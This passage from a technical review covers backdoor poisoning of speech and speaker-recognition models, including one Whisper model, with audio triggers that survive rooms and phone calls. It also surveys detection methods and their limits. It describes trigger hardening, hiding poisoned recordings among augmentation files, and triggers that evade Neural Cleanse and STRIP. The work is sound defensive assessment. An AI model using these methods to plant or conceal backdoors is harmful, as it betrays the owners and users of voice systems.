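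### How sound changes on its way to the model

No loudspeaker reproduces every frequency equally well, and the small one in a phone is weak at low frequencies. Microphones have uneven responses too, and many phones and laptops reduce noise and adjust the volume automatically. In a room, the microphone picks up the sound directly and then again as echoes from the walls, floor and furniture.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Devil in the Room*, describe these echoes with the room impulse response, which is the recording a microphone would make of a single, extremely short click. Speech behaves like a long series of such clicks of different sizes. Each one sets off the same pattern of echoes, and the microphone records the sum, which is the convolution of the speech with the room impulse response. Chen's team write the result as this convolution plus noise. With the devices included, the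 model receives

$$y = q * r * \ell * T(x) + b$$

where $T(x)$ is the triggered speech, $*$ stands for convolution, $b$ is background noise, and $\ell$, $r$ and $q$ are the impulse responses of the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone.

Even one echo acts as a filter. Suppose a wall returns the sound at half its amplitude, 10 milliseconds after the direct sound. At multiples of 100 Hz, the echo is in step with the direct sound and raises the amplitude to 1.5 times the original. Halfway between those frequencies, the echo is out of step and halves the amplitude. Frequencies only 50 Hz apart can therefore differ in strength by a factor of three, and a real room adds thousands of echoes.

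Reverberation time is the time a sound takes to fade by 60 decibels, to a millionth of its power, after its source stops. In a furnished room it is often around half a second. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the power of the speech, $P_s$, with the power of the noise, $P_n$:

$$\text{signal-to-noise ratio} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{P_s}{P_n} \text{ decibels}$$

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, the speech is 100 times as powerful as the noise, and at 5 decibels about three times. A traditional telephone line carries only about 300 to 3,400 Hz, though many newer calls reach about 7,000 Hz.

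The equation helps predict which triggers should survive. GDBack's trigger is itself a filter, and filters of this kind have the same combined effect in any order. Apart from noise, playing triggered speech in a room therefore gives the same result as recording clean speech there and adding the trigger afterwards. The room changes the speech but leaves the trigger fully present. PhaseBack is probably more fragile, because the room shifts the phase values that it sets to fixed values. Echoes would tend to cover a very brief change such as PaddingBack's, but should leave a slow rise and fall in loudness mostly intact. An assessor can use these predictions to decide what to test first, but not to skip a test.

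### Reverberation and noise added in software

Xiong and colleagues distorted LibriSpeech recordings and ran them through an ECAPA-TDNN model containing the GDBack backdoor. Making the recordings 20% louder or quieter, or shifting them by 80 milliseconds, left the attack success rate between 99.6% and 99.8%. Reverberation and background sound had larger effects.

The team do not report untriggered target rates for these conditions, so part of the attack success could come from damaged speech that the model would assign to the target anyway. The last two columns below give the highest untriggered target rate consistent with the clean accuracy, and the smallest increase over that rate that the trigger could be causing. Both assume that all 251 speakers have the same number of test recordings.

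| Condition | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Highest possible untriggered target rate | Smallest effect of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distortion | 98.9% | 99.7% | 1% | 99 points |
| Reverberation, 0.2 s | 83.2% | 96.2% | 17% | 79 points |
| Reverberation, 0.5 s | 55.3% | 89.6% | 45% | 45 points |
| Reverberation, 0.8 s | 40.2% | 82.0% | 60% | 22 points |
| Noise, 20 dB | 81.7% | 99.1% | 18% | 81 points |
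| Noise, 5 dB | 45.8% | 98.2% | 54% | 44 points |
| Other speech, 20 dB | 88.2% | 99.0% | 12% | 87 points |
| Other speech, 5 dB | 49.2% | 88.2% | 51% | 37 points |
| Music, 20 dB | 79.4% | 99.5% | 21% | 79 points |
| Music, 5 dB | 28.7% | 97.0% | 72% | 25 points |

The backdoor must have survived every condition to some extent, but it is unclear how well it survived the harshest ones. With loud music, the trigger could account for almost all of the 97.0% or for only about a quarter of the recordings.

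The true untriggered target rates are probably well below the limits, because a model that misidentifies voices would normally spread its errors over many speakers. The rates may still be substantial, because poisoning 5% of the training set gave the target more than ten times as many recordings as the average speaker, and a model that cannot recognise a voice may favour the most common label in its training data. Xiong's team had already run the distorted speech without the trigger to measure clean accuracy, so they could have measured these rates by counting how often the model identified the speaker as the target.

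Few owners would keep using a model that identifies 28.7% of speakers correctly. The model is closer to a working system under the milder conditions, where the trigger's effect is at least 79 points.

### Playing triggers through the air

Xiong and colleagues also played triggered speech from a smartphone and recorded it with a computer 1 metre away, in an ordinary room without soundproofing. They used 200 recordings for each network.

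| Network | Attack success rate, file | Attack success rate, through the air |
|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 100.0% | 96.5% |
| x-vector | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| RawNet3 | 96.0% | 78.0% |

The result for x-vector changed by one recording. For RawNet3, the attack failed on 36 more recordings than before, which is too many to attribute to chance. Yet RawNet3 was the least affected network when the same team removed high frequencies, so a network's resistance to one kind of distortion is a poor predictor of its resistance to another.

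These tests include neither an untriggered target rate nor a clean accuracy for speech played through the air, so we can't calculate even the rough limit used above. All the recordings also went through one phone in one room. Two thousand recordings would have given a more precise result for that room, but wouldn't have shown what happens in other rooms.

Lan and colleagues tested FlowMur, their quiet noise trigger, in more detail. They used a laboratory of about 4 by 5 metres with 38 decibels of background noise, and a restaurant of about 8 by 6 metres with 50 decibels. An iPhone 13 played the recordings at about the volume of normal conversation, and a MacBook 1 metre away recorded them. The first two rows of the table come from their main tests with files.

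| Place and words | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| File, English commands | 97.24% | 99.83% |
| File, Persian football terms | 97.75% | 98.29% |
| Laboratory, English | 94.81% | 82.67% |
| Laboratory, Persian | 88.04% | 80.48% |
| Restaurant, English | 72.69% | 63.56% |
| Restaurant, Persian | 69.86% | 60.69% |

FlowMur's attack success fell along with clean accuracy as the noise increased, unlike in the GDBack tests, so the model was clearly not labelling damaged speech as the target word by default. This fits the explanation based on training labels, because FlowMur leaves every label correct and gives the target no extra recordings, but the two attacks differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it.

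Using a Dell laptop as the loudspeaker or the microphone changed attack success by at most about 5 percentage points. Distance had a larger effect. Lan's team tested 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, and both clean accuracy and attack success fell as the distance grew, especially in the restaurant.

Attackers can prepare a trigger for these conditions. Chen and colleagues report that Shi's team, who carried out the first physical attack of this kind in 2022, simulated room distortions when optimising their trigger. Lan's team used background noise when designing their trigger and also added it to the poisoned recordings. In one setting at 1 metre, this raised attack success by 8.06 percentage points and clean accuracy by 7.41. An assessor who builds practice models should therefore train some of them on triggers with added noise and echoes, or the practice backdoors may be easier to disrupt than a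 real one.

Physical triggers can also be hard to hear. *Inaudible Backdoor Attack via Stealthy Frequency Trigger Injection in Audio Spectrogram* (2024) tested hotword and speaker recognition and reports attack success rates of more than 98.2% on audio files and 81.0% in physical tests. Ordinary phones and laptops can play its triggers, which had less than half the power of the background noise.

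*MASTERKEY* tested an attack on speaker verification by playing its synthetic voice from a loudspeaker to an iPhone 12 at distances of 0.2 to 1 metre, then using the recordings against 310 enrolled people on four poisoned models. It reports success rates mostly above 80%, with no clear decline over distance. The measured sound level fell from 79 to 65 decibels, as physics predicts for sound spreading in the open air. The microphone was therefore probably receiving mainly direct sound and few echoes, so the result is weak evidence about an attack from across a room.

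### Live speech and played recordings

Lan and colleagues also asked six people to speak to the model while a phone 1 metre away played the trigger. Each person said every command ten times without the trigger and ten times with it. Clean accuracy was above 90% and attack success above 79% for all six.

This arrangement differs from playing a finished recording. Gaubitch and Looney point out in *On the Role of Room Acoustics in Audio Presentation Attack Detection* that live speech passes through one room response, while speech recorded in one room and replayed in another passes through two. A played recording also carries the effects of the loudspeaker. The test should match what the attacker would do. If the attacker would play a noise while the owner is talking, the assessor needs a person speaking live and a separate loudspeaker for the trigger. If the attacker would play altered speech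 from a phone, playing a recording is a realistic test. For a backdoor tied to one person's ordinary voice, that person should speak in the room if possible.

### Telephone lines

The Imperial College backdoor is triggered by a particular speaker's voice, so the team expected it to survive poor sound. They trained three Whisper-medium models to write a fixed phrase when Judi Dench spoke, then tested them on recordings of her that had been distorted in software. For every condition, *You Are the Trigger* gives the untriggered target rate, which is how often the models wrote the phrase when given other people's speech with the same distortion.

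| Condition | Attack success rate | Untriggered target rate |
|---|---|---|
| No distortion | 90.2% ± 14.3 | 1.7% ± 2.9 |
| Noise, 10 dB | 81.4% ± 27.7 | 2.1% ± 3.6 |
| Reverberation, 0.3 s | 83.5% ± 25.4 | 1.3% ± 2.2 |
| Telephone band, 300–3,400 Hz | 53.2% ± 49.0 | 0% |

Almost none of the attack success comes from damaged speech, since other people's recordings rarely produced the phrase.

For the telephone band, the standard deviation over the three training runs is nearly as large as the average. If the three success rates are $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, then

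$$a_1 + a_2 + a_3 = 159.6, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{3}(a_i - 53.2)^2 = 2 \times 49.0^2 = 4802$$

Because every rate must lie between 0% and 100%, one run must have reached no more than about 2%, another about 57% to 63%, and the third at least 96%. The telephone band almost disabled one backdoor and left another nearly intact. The average was 53.2%, but only one of the three models had a backdoor that worked about half the time.

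The same calculation gives one run at about 50% and two above 94% with noise, and one at about 54% and two at 96% or more with reverberation. Even without distortion, the weakest run reached only about 74%. The same model was probably the weakest each time. If so, noise and reverberation barely affected the two strong backdoors but weakened the third considerably.

The team suggest that the backdoor relies partly on voice features outside the telephone band. Some models apparently depend on those features far more than others, even when their training differed only in random choices. An owner who uses a suspect model for phone calls therefore has to test that particular model over the phone. Passing that test would not clear the model for use with a full-bandwidth microphone.

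*MASTERKEY* tested its trigger over a real telephone call, playing it into one phone and running the model on the sound that arrived at the other. The call noticeably reduced attack success when the model had been poisoned with the original trigger. It made little difference when models had been poisoned with a version that imitated a phone line, with added noise, a narrow frequency band and coarser digital resolution, even though the trigger played into the call was still the original.

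The size of the effect is less certain. *MASTERKEY* reports 80% success over the phone on all six networks, but also an average of more than 60%, and does not reconcile the two figures. A high success rate is weak evidence of a backdoor in Vgg-M and ECAPA, because both accepted the trigger for more than half of people even before poisoning. The paper lacks a control showing how often unpoisoned networks accept the trigger over the same call.

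GDBack's trigger acts mainly around 4 kHz, just above the traditional telephone band but within the range of many newer calls. An assessor should find out which kinds of call a system receives and test each one. The test should use real calls where possible, because a simple frequency filter doesn't reproduce the compression and noise reduction that a phone network applies. If customers enrol by phone, the enrolment recordings should go through a call too.

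### When the room is the trigger

In their TrojanRoom attack, Chen and colleagues used a room's own echoes as the trigger instead of designing one to survive the room. The attacker speaks normally in the room and needs no loudspeaker, so a check for live speech would not stop him.

The first test used a meeting room of 6.0 by 5.5 metres. A loudspeaker played a tone that rose from 20 Hz to 20 kHz, and the room impulse response was calculated from a recording made 1.5 metres away. Then 10% of the training recordings were convolved with this response and given the target label. Both a speech command recogniser and a speaker recogniser learned to associate the room impulse response with that label.

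A real attacker could hardly carry this equipment into the victim's room, so for the full attack the team used a neural network to generate likely impulse responses from general information such as the room's size, wall materials and microphone position. Developers routinely add artificial echoes to training speech, and the team hid the poisoned recordings among the resulting files. Across six systems and five rooms, the attack succeeded over 92% of the time for speech commands and over 97% for speaker recognition, even at distances of more than 5 metres. Clean accuracy fell by less than 3 percentage points.

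The owner would soon notice if every sound in the room activated the backdoor, so Chen's team limited it to one source class, such as a single command or speaker. An attack success rate for this kind of backdoor should count only recordings from the source class. With ten equally common commands, a perfect attack on one of them would give a rate of about 11% under the usual definition, because eight of the nine non-target commands would still be recognised correctly.

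The assessor can only find this backdoor by testing in the room where the system will stand, or by measuring that room's impulse response and convolving it with clean test recordings in software. The assessor should tabulate how often the model gives each answer for each true word or speaker, then repeat the test with impulse responses from other rooms with a similar reverberation time. If the model consistently mistakes one word for another in the system's intended room but makes ordinary, scattered errors elsewhere, the room is probably acting as a trigger. The assessor should also run the same test on an unpoisoned model, since some words are easier to confuse in an echoing room.

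The attack assumes that walls and furniture stay mostly the same. Moving the microphone or changing the furnishings might weaken it, but an owner would have to measure the effect before relying on either change as a defence.

### What a physical test should record

Published physical tests differ in how much they report, which makes some of them hard to interpret or repeat.

| Detail | Xiong and colleagues | Lan and colleagues | *MASTERKEY* (through the air) |
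|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | Smartphone and computer, no models named | Models named, two of each kind | Models named |
| Distance | 1 m | 0.5 to 4 m | 0.2 to 1 m |
| Room | Ordinary room, no size given | Two rooms, with sizes | Not described |
| Sound levels | Not given | Background and playback | Trigger at each distance |
| Accuracy on clean speech through the air | Not given | Given | Not given |
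| Untriggered target rate through the air | Not given | Not given | Not given |

An assessor can fill these gaps by running the same recordings as files and through the air, each with and without the trigger. Clean accuracy and the untriggered target rate both come from the untriggered recordings, so the second measure needs no extra runs. The devices, their positions and the volume should stay the same for triggered and untriggered speech. Alternating between the two also prevents a change in background noise, such as a fan switching on, from affecting only one of them.

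For a success rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent recordings, the margin of error is about $2\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For RawNet3's 78% on 200 recordings, that is about 6 percentage points. This margin covers only the choice of recordings, not differences between rooms. If the system will run in several places, 50 recordings in each of four rooms would be more informative than 200 in one, and the report should give the results for each room separately.

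## Detecting poisoned recordings, backdoored models and triggered speech

The tests described so far work only if the assessor tries a trigger close to the attacker's. Detection methods instead look for traces of a backdoor in the training recordings, the finished model or the model's responses to incoming speech. The methods available to an assessor depend mainly on what the owner or supplier will hand over.

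| When | What the assessor needs | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The recordings and their labels | Label counts, transcription, speaker verification |
| Before training | The recordings and a trial model trained on them | Activation clustering, spectral signatures |
| After training | The model file and some clean recordings | Neural Cleanse |
| After training or in use | The model's internal values and some clean recordings | Beatrix |
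| In use | The model's probabilities and some clean recordings | STRIP-ViTA, SpeechGuard |
| In use | The model's final answers and some clean recordings | STEP |

### Checking the training recordings

The simplest check is to count the recordings under each label, because an attacker who relabels recordings adds them to the target label. With 251 speakers and a poisoning rate of 5%, as in the GDBack tests, the target has about 5.4% of all recordings, while an average speaker has 0.4%. In the single-target click attack by Fortier and colleagues, the target would have had about 1,080 segments if it started with the average of 21. Counting is less reliable for command recognition, where each word already has many recordings. A supplier who controls the whole dataset can also equalize the counts.

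A trusted transcription model can be used to check whether the spoken words match the labels. In the invented company's training set, 500 of the 10,000 recordings are poisoned. If the model gets 5% of single words wrong, its output will differ from the label on almost all of the 500 poisoned recordings and about 475 of the clean ones, so about half of the flagged recordings are poisoned. With only 50 poisoned recordings, the share falls to about one in eleven. Sorting the flagged recordings by label helps, because the poisoned ones all have the target's label while ordinary transcription errors are spread over many words.

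This check works only if the trigger leaves the words recognisable, as GDBack's did in Xiong and colleagues' Whisper test. But GDBack attacks speaker identification, where the words are irrelevant and the false label is a person's name. For that task, the assessor can compare the recordings under each label using a trusted speaker verification model. Most pairs under an unpoisoned label will sound like the same person, whereas a poisoned label will contain many different voices.

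Comparing each recording with the average for its label could flag the wrong recordings. In the GDBack example, more than 90% of the recordings labeled as the target's come from other people, so the genuine ones would look like outliers. A recording known to come from the target is a safer reference. None of these checks works against FlowMur, the quiet noise trigger, because its attacker leaves every label correct.

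Activation clustering and spectral signatures, both from 2018, examine how a trial model processes the training recordings. In activation clustering, the assessor saves the values from the model's last hidden layer, groups them by label and splits each group into two clusters. The two clusters are usually similar if the label is clean, but a poisoned label may split into genuine and triggered recordings, because the model uses different features to reach the same answer for each.

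Spectral signatures give each recording a score. If $h(x_i)$ is the list of internal values for recording $i$, $\mu$ the average for its label, and $v$ the direction in which the values under that label vary most, the score is

$$s_i = \big((h(x_i) - \mu)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The assessor removes the recordings with the highest scores and retrains the model. Suppose a label has 900 genuine recordings at position 0 along $v$ and 100 triggered ones at position 10. The average is 1, so the genuine recordings score 1 and the triggered ones score 81. If the label instead has 100 genuine recordings and 900 triggered ones, the average is 9, so the genuine recordings score 81 and the triggered ones score 1. The assessor would then remove the genuine recordings and keep the triggered ones.

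That reversal is a danger in speaker identification, where the triggered recordings can easily outnumber the target's own. It can also happen with FlowMur, which usually puts the trigger in 70% of the target word's recordings. An assessor should listen to samples from both groups before removing anything.

There is little evidence on how well activation clustering or spectral signatures work for speech. In 2023, Lan and colleagues listed fine-tuning, pruning, STRIP and Beatrix as the only defences shown to work on audio. Wang and colleagues compared STEP only with methods that need neither the training data nor the model's internals, and they class spectral signatures as needing both. Neither team gives a detection rate on speech for activation clustering or spectral signatures.

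### Searching a finished model for a trigger

Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model. A backdoor is a shortcut to the attacker's target class, so getting the model to assign every input to that class should take a much smaller change to the inputs than getting it to assign them all to any other class (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019, *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*).

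For each class $t$, a search looks for a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$ that controls where the pattern replaces the input and how strongly. It minimises

$$\sum_{x} \text{loss}\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot p),\, t\big) + \lambda \|m\|_1$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The first part is small when the altered inputs all get the label $t$. The second part, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the mask small. The result for each class is a mask size $L_t = \|m\|_1$, and the anomaly index shows how unusual that size is:

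$$\text{anomaly index} = \frac{|L_t - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{median distance from the median}}$$

The assessor treats a class as suspicious if its mask is unusually small and its index is above 2.

Suppose the search on a ten-word model gives mask sizes of 92, 95, 97, 98, 100, 101, 103, 105 and 108 for nine of the words and 40 for "open". The median is 99 and the median distance from it is 4. The index for "open" is $59/(1.4826 \times 4)$, or about 9.9, far above the threshold. If the mask for "open" had size 90, it would still be the smallest of the ten, but its index would be only 1.5 and the test would miss the backdoor.

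GDBack escaped detection in this way. Its true target had an anomaly index of 1.71, but several innocent speakers had similar or higher values, so a threshold low enough to catch the target would also have flagged innocent speakers. Even the standard threshold of 2 causes false alarms when there are many speakers. If the mask sizes of 251 innocent speakers followed a bell curve, about six would be small enough to exceed that threshold by chance.

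The search suits added sounds because the same small addition works on every recording. If the trigger is a sound $t$, then

$$T(x) - x = t$$

For a filter with impulse response $h$, the difference is

$$T(x) - x = h * x - x$$

which changes with the speech. No single pattern can reproduce it. It is also large. GDBack leaves the strength of each frequency almost unchanged but shifts its phase by some angle $\phi$, and the difference between the shifted and original waves has $2|\sin(\phi/2)|$ times the original amplitude. At half a cycle, that is twice the amplitude of the speech at that frequency. A change that people barely hear is therefore a very large one by the measure Neural Cleanse uses. Changes of speed, pitch or voice cause the same problem, and a short sound that can occur anywhere in a recording is harder to find than one at a fixed place.

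A better search for triggers that alter speech would look for the mildest filter, pitch shift or change of speed that makes the model assign most recordings to one class. For phase triggers, Xiong and colleagues similarly suggest checking how sensitive a model is to controlled phase corrections, but they did not test this as a detection method.

Gao and colleagues list further limits of Neural Cleanse. It works less well on large triggers and on models with many triggers or targets, and the pattern it recovers may not resemble the real trigger. The search also has to run once per class and can take days (they mention a case that took 17), so it is poorly suited to a model with thousands of speakers. Gao and colleagues describe the method as needing only the model's outputs, but Wang and colleagues place trigger reconstruction among the methods that need the model's internals. Wang and colleagues'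 description is more useful for planning, because the usual search relies on gradients, which measure how each small change to the input affects the output.

For each recording, Beatrix (2023) multiplies the outputs of pairs of neurons in a layer to capture which neurons tend to be active together. It then uses a statistical test to find a label whose recordings do not all produce similar patterns. The idea is that a triggered recording of "stop" may get the label "open" but should still look different inside the network from a real "open".

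Lan's team tested Beatrix on speech commands, with a threshold of $e^2$ (about 7.4) for the method's own anomaly index. When the trigger was a whistle, at a fixed or varying position, Beatrix detected the target word in both their English and Persian models and flagged no other word. It also detected FlowMur's target in the Persian model but missed it in the English one, so a single Beatrix result isn't enough to clear a model.

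### Mixing incoming speech with other recordings

An owner who cannot inspect the model can still test each incoming recording. *STRIP* (2019) introduced such a test for images, and Gao's team extended it to text and audio as STRIP-ViTA. The software mixes several copies of the recording, each with a different clean recording, and runs the mixtures through the model. The model's answers should be uncertain or vary for ordinary speech, because each mixture contains two voices, but a strong trigger should keep producing the attacker's target output.

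The method measures this with entropy, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer. With $N$ mixtures, $M$ possible answers and a probability $y_{n,i}$ for answer $i$ to mixture $n$, the score is

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

The next table uses invented probabilities for a model with four words and three mixtures of each recording.

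| Recording | Mixture | Open | Close | Start | Stop | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean "close" | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.65 |
| Clean "close" | 2 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.57 |
| Clean "close" | 3 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.49 |
| Triggered "close" | 1 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Triggered "close" | 2 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Triggered "close" | 3 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |

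The averages are 1.57 for the clean recording and 0.25 for the triggered one, on a scale from 0 to 2. A threshold of 0.8 would separate them.

However, the formula only averages the uncertainty of each answer, so it misses disagreement between answers. Suppose the model labels three mixtures of a clean recording "open", "close" and "stop", each with a probability of 0.97 and 0.01 for each other word. The score is 0.24, as low as for the triggered recording. Averaging the three sets of probabilities before calculating the entropy gives 1.65 for this recording and 0.26 for the triggered one. An assessor with an overconfident model should try this version or count how often the label changes.

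The owner sets the threshold using only clean recordings. For example, to allow 1% false alarms on 2,000 clean recordings, the owner uses the 20th-lowest score. Each model needs its own threshold. On one of Gao's speech models, the threshold for 3% false alarms was 0.066, so even the triggered recording in the invented example would have passed.

Gao and colleagues tested STRIP-ViTA on spoken digits, with a burst of random noise as the trigger. They used two networks, one that took the audio as a one-dimensional signal and one that took a spectrogram. They made 100 mixtures from each recording they tested.

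| False alarms allowed | Triggered speech missed, one-dimensional network | Triggered speech missed, spectrogram network |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.05% | 4.65% |
| 3% | 5.30% | 5.45% |
| 1% | 7.10% | 7.80% |
| 0.5% | 9.85% | 9.35% |

Some of the missed recordings were harmless because the trigger had failed to change the label. Excluding them lowers the miss rate at 3% false alarms to 3.55% for the one-dimensional network but doesn't change the other network's rate of 5.45%. The paper's abstract gives 3.55% as the average for audio, but the average of the two networks is 4.5%. In the original papers, "false rejection" means a false alarm and "false acceptance" means a miss.

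The method worked with noise lasting from 0.3 seconds to the full second. It also worked with two triggers for two different words, missing 3.65% and 2.45% of triggered recordings at a 3% false alarm rate. It needs the model's probabilities but not its internal values. Gao's team found that ten mixtures were enough for speech, which raised the processing time per recording only from 1.58 to 2.56 milliseconds.

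All these triggers were noise, which survives mixing well, but FlowMur's trigger does not. When Lan's team ran STRIP on their models, it detected whistle triggers, but the entropy scores of clean and FlowMur recordings overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them. They attribute this to the trigger's low volume and changing position, which often places it underneath speech. A quiet trigger can therefore work in an ordinary recording but lose its effect when another person's voice covers it.

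### SpeechGuard: detecting and cleaning

*SpeechGuard* (Xin and Lv, 2026) adds a second stage that tries to clean the flagged speech so that the user still gets an answer. The manuscript was posted in 2026 but is the accepted version of a 2024 conference paper.

The first stage is STRIP with one change. STRIP adds the other recordings at whatever volume they have, which may drown a quiet speaker or hardly affect a loud one. SpeechGuard adjusts each one to a fixed signal-to-noise ratio. If the incoming recording is $x$, the added one $p$ and the chosen ratio $q$ decibels, the mixture is $x + \alpha p$ with

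$$\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_t x^2(t)}{10^{q/10}\sum_t p^2(t)}}$$

Xin and Lv used 10 decibels, so the added recording always had a tenth of the input's power. They do not report results for unmodified STRIP on the same models, so we can't tell how much the change helped.

The second stage uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds a version of it, to produce a mask over the spectrogram. The ideal mask is 1 in each cell (one frequency band in one frame) where the speech has more energy than the trigger, and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the spectrogram by the mask silences the cells marked 0, and the software then turns the result back into sound. Xin and Lv also tried a softer mask that only reduces those cells. It kept more of the speech but gave worse results, because the backdoor responded to what was left of the trigger.

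They tested both stages on two collections of spoken words, with two networks and a poisoning rate of 1%. The trigger they call ultrasonic had a frequency of 6 kHz, which people can hear. Each range in the table covers the four combinations of network and collection.

| Trigger | Missed at 1% false alarms | Attack success rate after cleaning | Triggered speech correctly recognised after cleaning | Accuracy lost when cleaning untriggered speech |
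|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0% to 5.85% | 0.76% to 2.91% | 61% to 87% | 14 to 36 points |
| Environmental noise | 0% to 16.10% | 0.35% to 6.46% | 86% to 93% | 6 to 11 points |
| 6 kHz tone | 0.70% to 9.95% | 1.08% to 9.38% | 91% to 95% | 1 to 9 points |

Detection depended heavily on the network. At a 1% false alarm rate, it missed at most 1.5% of triggers of any type with the convolutional network, but up to 16.1% with the recurrent network. Allowing 5% false alarms reduced the 16.1% to 6.5%, but detection with the recurrent network still missed 10% of environmental noise triggers on the other collection.

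Cleaning removed almost all of the attack's effect, but how much speech it also removed depended on the trigger. A 6 kHz tone occupies few cells of the spectrogram, so the mask removes little speech. Random noise covers the whole spectrogram, so the mask removes enough speech that the model misrecognises up to 39% of words. The last column matters because every false alarm puts an innocent user's speech through the same cleaning.

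These results may be hard to reproduce in a working system. Xin and Lv trained the autoencoder on 100 flagged recordings paired with their clean versions, which supplied the correct masks. A real defender would not have the clean versions. The method also assumes that speech and trigger occupy mostly different cells. A trigger that changes pitch or voice leaves nothing separate to mask, and masking the magnitudes would not undo GDBack's phase change.

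### STEP: mixing and distorting

STEP mixes each recording with another voice and also tests whether its label survives slight changes in sound quality. Clean speech keeps its label under these changes, but some triggers stop working. The room echoes used as triggers in TrojanRoom, for example, fail in a different acoustic environment. STEP therefore flags recordings whose labels are too stable when another voice is added or too unstable when the recording conditions change.

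For each incoming recording, STEP makes 15 mixtures, five at each of three volumes, and counts how often the model's label changes. It also makes 11 distorted copies with added noise, artificial echoes, lower sampling rates, filters or small changes of speed, and checks which ones change the label. Two detectors trained only on clean speech score the results. The final score is a weighted average that gives more weight to the detector whose scores vary less on clean speech. STEP has to run the model 26 extra times per recording, but it needs only the model's final labels, which many commercial services provide.

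Wang and colleagues tested it on an x-vector model trained to identify 251 speakers, with a poisoning rate of 20%. That rate is far higher than in most of the attacks described earlier, so weaker backdoors might give different results. The next table gives equal error rates, here for false alarms and misses.

| Trigger | STRIP | STEP |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental sound | 0.12% | 0.31% |
| Ultrasonic tone | 0.52% | 0.06% |
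| Fixed tone | 0.77% | 0.51% |
| Pitch with masking | 14.51% | 8.47% |
| Audio effect (JingleBack) | 18.97% | 8.13% |
| Emotional tone (EmoBack) | 29.67% | 6.78% |
| Room echoes (TrojanRoom) | 30.19% | 7.53% |
| Average | 13.54% | 4.54% |

STRIP detects added sounds about as well as STEP, but it does worse on changed speech. It misses about three in ten EmoBack recordings even if the owner accepts false alarms on three in ten clean ones. When STEP used only mixing, it did even worse, with an equal error rate of 45.30% on EmoBack, close to guessing. Using only the distorted copies gave 6.60%, so almost all of STEP's success against that attack comes from them. They were less useful against the fixed tone, with an equal error rate of 17.47%.

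The team also tried three other methods designed for images. SCALE-UP looks for labels that stay the same when the input gets stronger, but it did no better than chance because the speech models first bring every recording to a standard volume. NEO, which replaces short stretches of a recording with noise, also failed. TeCo compares how well labels hold up under several kinds of distortion, but for most of these attacks it tended to rate clean recordings as more suspicious than triggered ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that the distortions damaged clean speech more than they damaged the triggers. On TrojanRoom, TeCo rated the triggered recording as more suspicious in only 4.77% of comparisons with a clean one. Reversing the score would have made it a good detector for that attack but a poor one for the ultrasonic tone. Since the direction of the effect depends on the trigger, there is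 good reason to look for labels that are too stable as well as too unstable.

STEP's average equal error rate was 3.59% on ECAPA-TDNN and 4.4% on an x-vector model that recognised commands instead of speakers. It rose to 10.6% and 11.7% on two other command recognition networks. In speaker verification, STEP had an equal error rate of 1.2% against the attack by Zhai and colleagues, which uses quiet tones.

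In another test of STEP, three kinds of triggered recording were played through a loudspeaker in a meeting room and recorded on three phones. The attack worked on 175 of the 180 recordings, and STEP flagged all 175. No false alarm rate is reported for clean speech played in the same room. That rate is important because the room's echoes and noise could make clean speech look unstable too.

The seven attacks did not include FlowMur or GDBack. The distorted copies might not expose GDBack, because STEP expects a trigger to be fragile under distortion, and GDBack often survived distortions that ruined ordinary speaker identification. Wang and colleagues argue that an adaptive attacker would struggle to evade both halves of the test, since a trigger that survives distortion will probably also dominate a mixture. They did not try to build such a trigger. Their argument seems to need testing, because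 FlowMur escaped STRIP even though its designers had added background noise to make it more robust.

STEP also does not yet work on transcripts. A small distortion can change a word or two in any long sentence, so checking only whether the transcript changed would flag nearly everything. Wang and colleagues propose measuring how similar the transcripts are instead.

### Why most alarms are false

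Triggered speech is probably very rare in normal use. Suppose 1 in 10,000 recordings contains a trigger, and a detector catches 95% of them with false alarms on 1% of clean recordings. Out of a million recordings, 100 contain a trigger and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged recordings contains a trigger.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of recordings contains a trigger, $d$ is the detection rate and $a$ the false alarm rate, then

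$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)a}$$

| Share of recordings with a trigger | Share of alarms that are real (95% detection, 1% false alarms) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 83% |
| 1% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% |

The first row is typical of a poisoned training set, so the same detector is far more useful for screening training recordings than for monitoring a system in use. An assessor who has the training data can train a trial model on it and run STRIP-ViTA or STEP on every recording.

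At STEP's average equal error rate of 4.54%, only about 1 alarm in 480 would be real in normal use. For half the alarms to be real with 95% detection, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%, or one in 10,500 clean recordings. The lowest false alarm rate in Gao's speech tests was 0.5%. To be 95% confident of a rate as low as 0.01%, an owner would need to test more than 30,000 clean recordings without a single false alarm. Gao's team used 2,000 clean recordings to set thresholds, and Xin and Lv used 1,000.

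Rare triggers cause another problem for SpeechGuard, whose autoencoder needs 100 flagged triggered recordings. If 1 in 10,000 recordings contains a trigger, the defender would have to screen about a million to collect that many, then separate them from more than 10,000 false alarms before using them.

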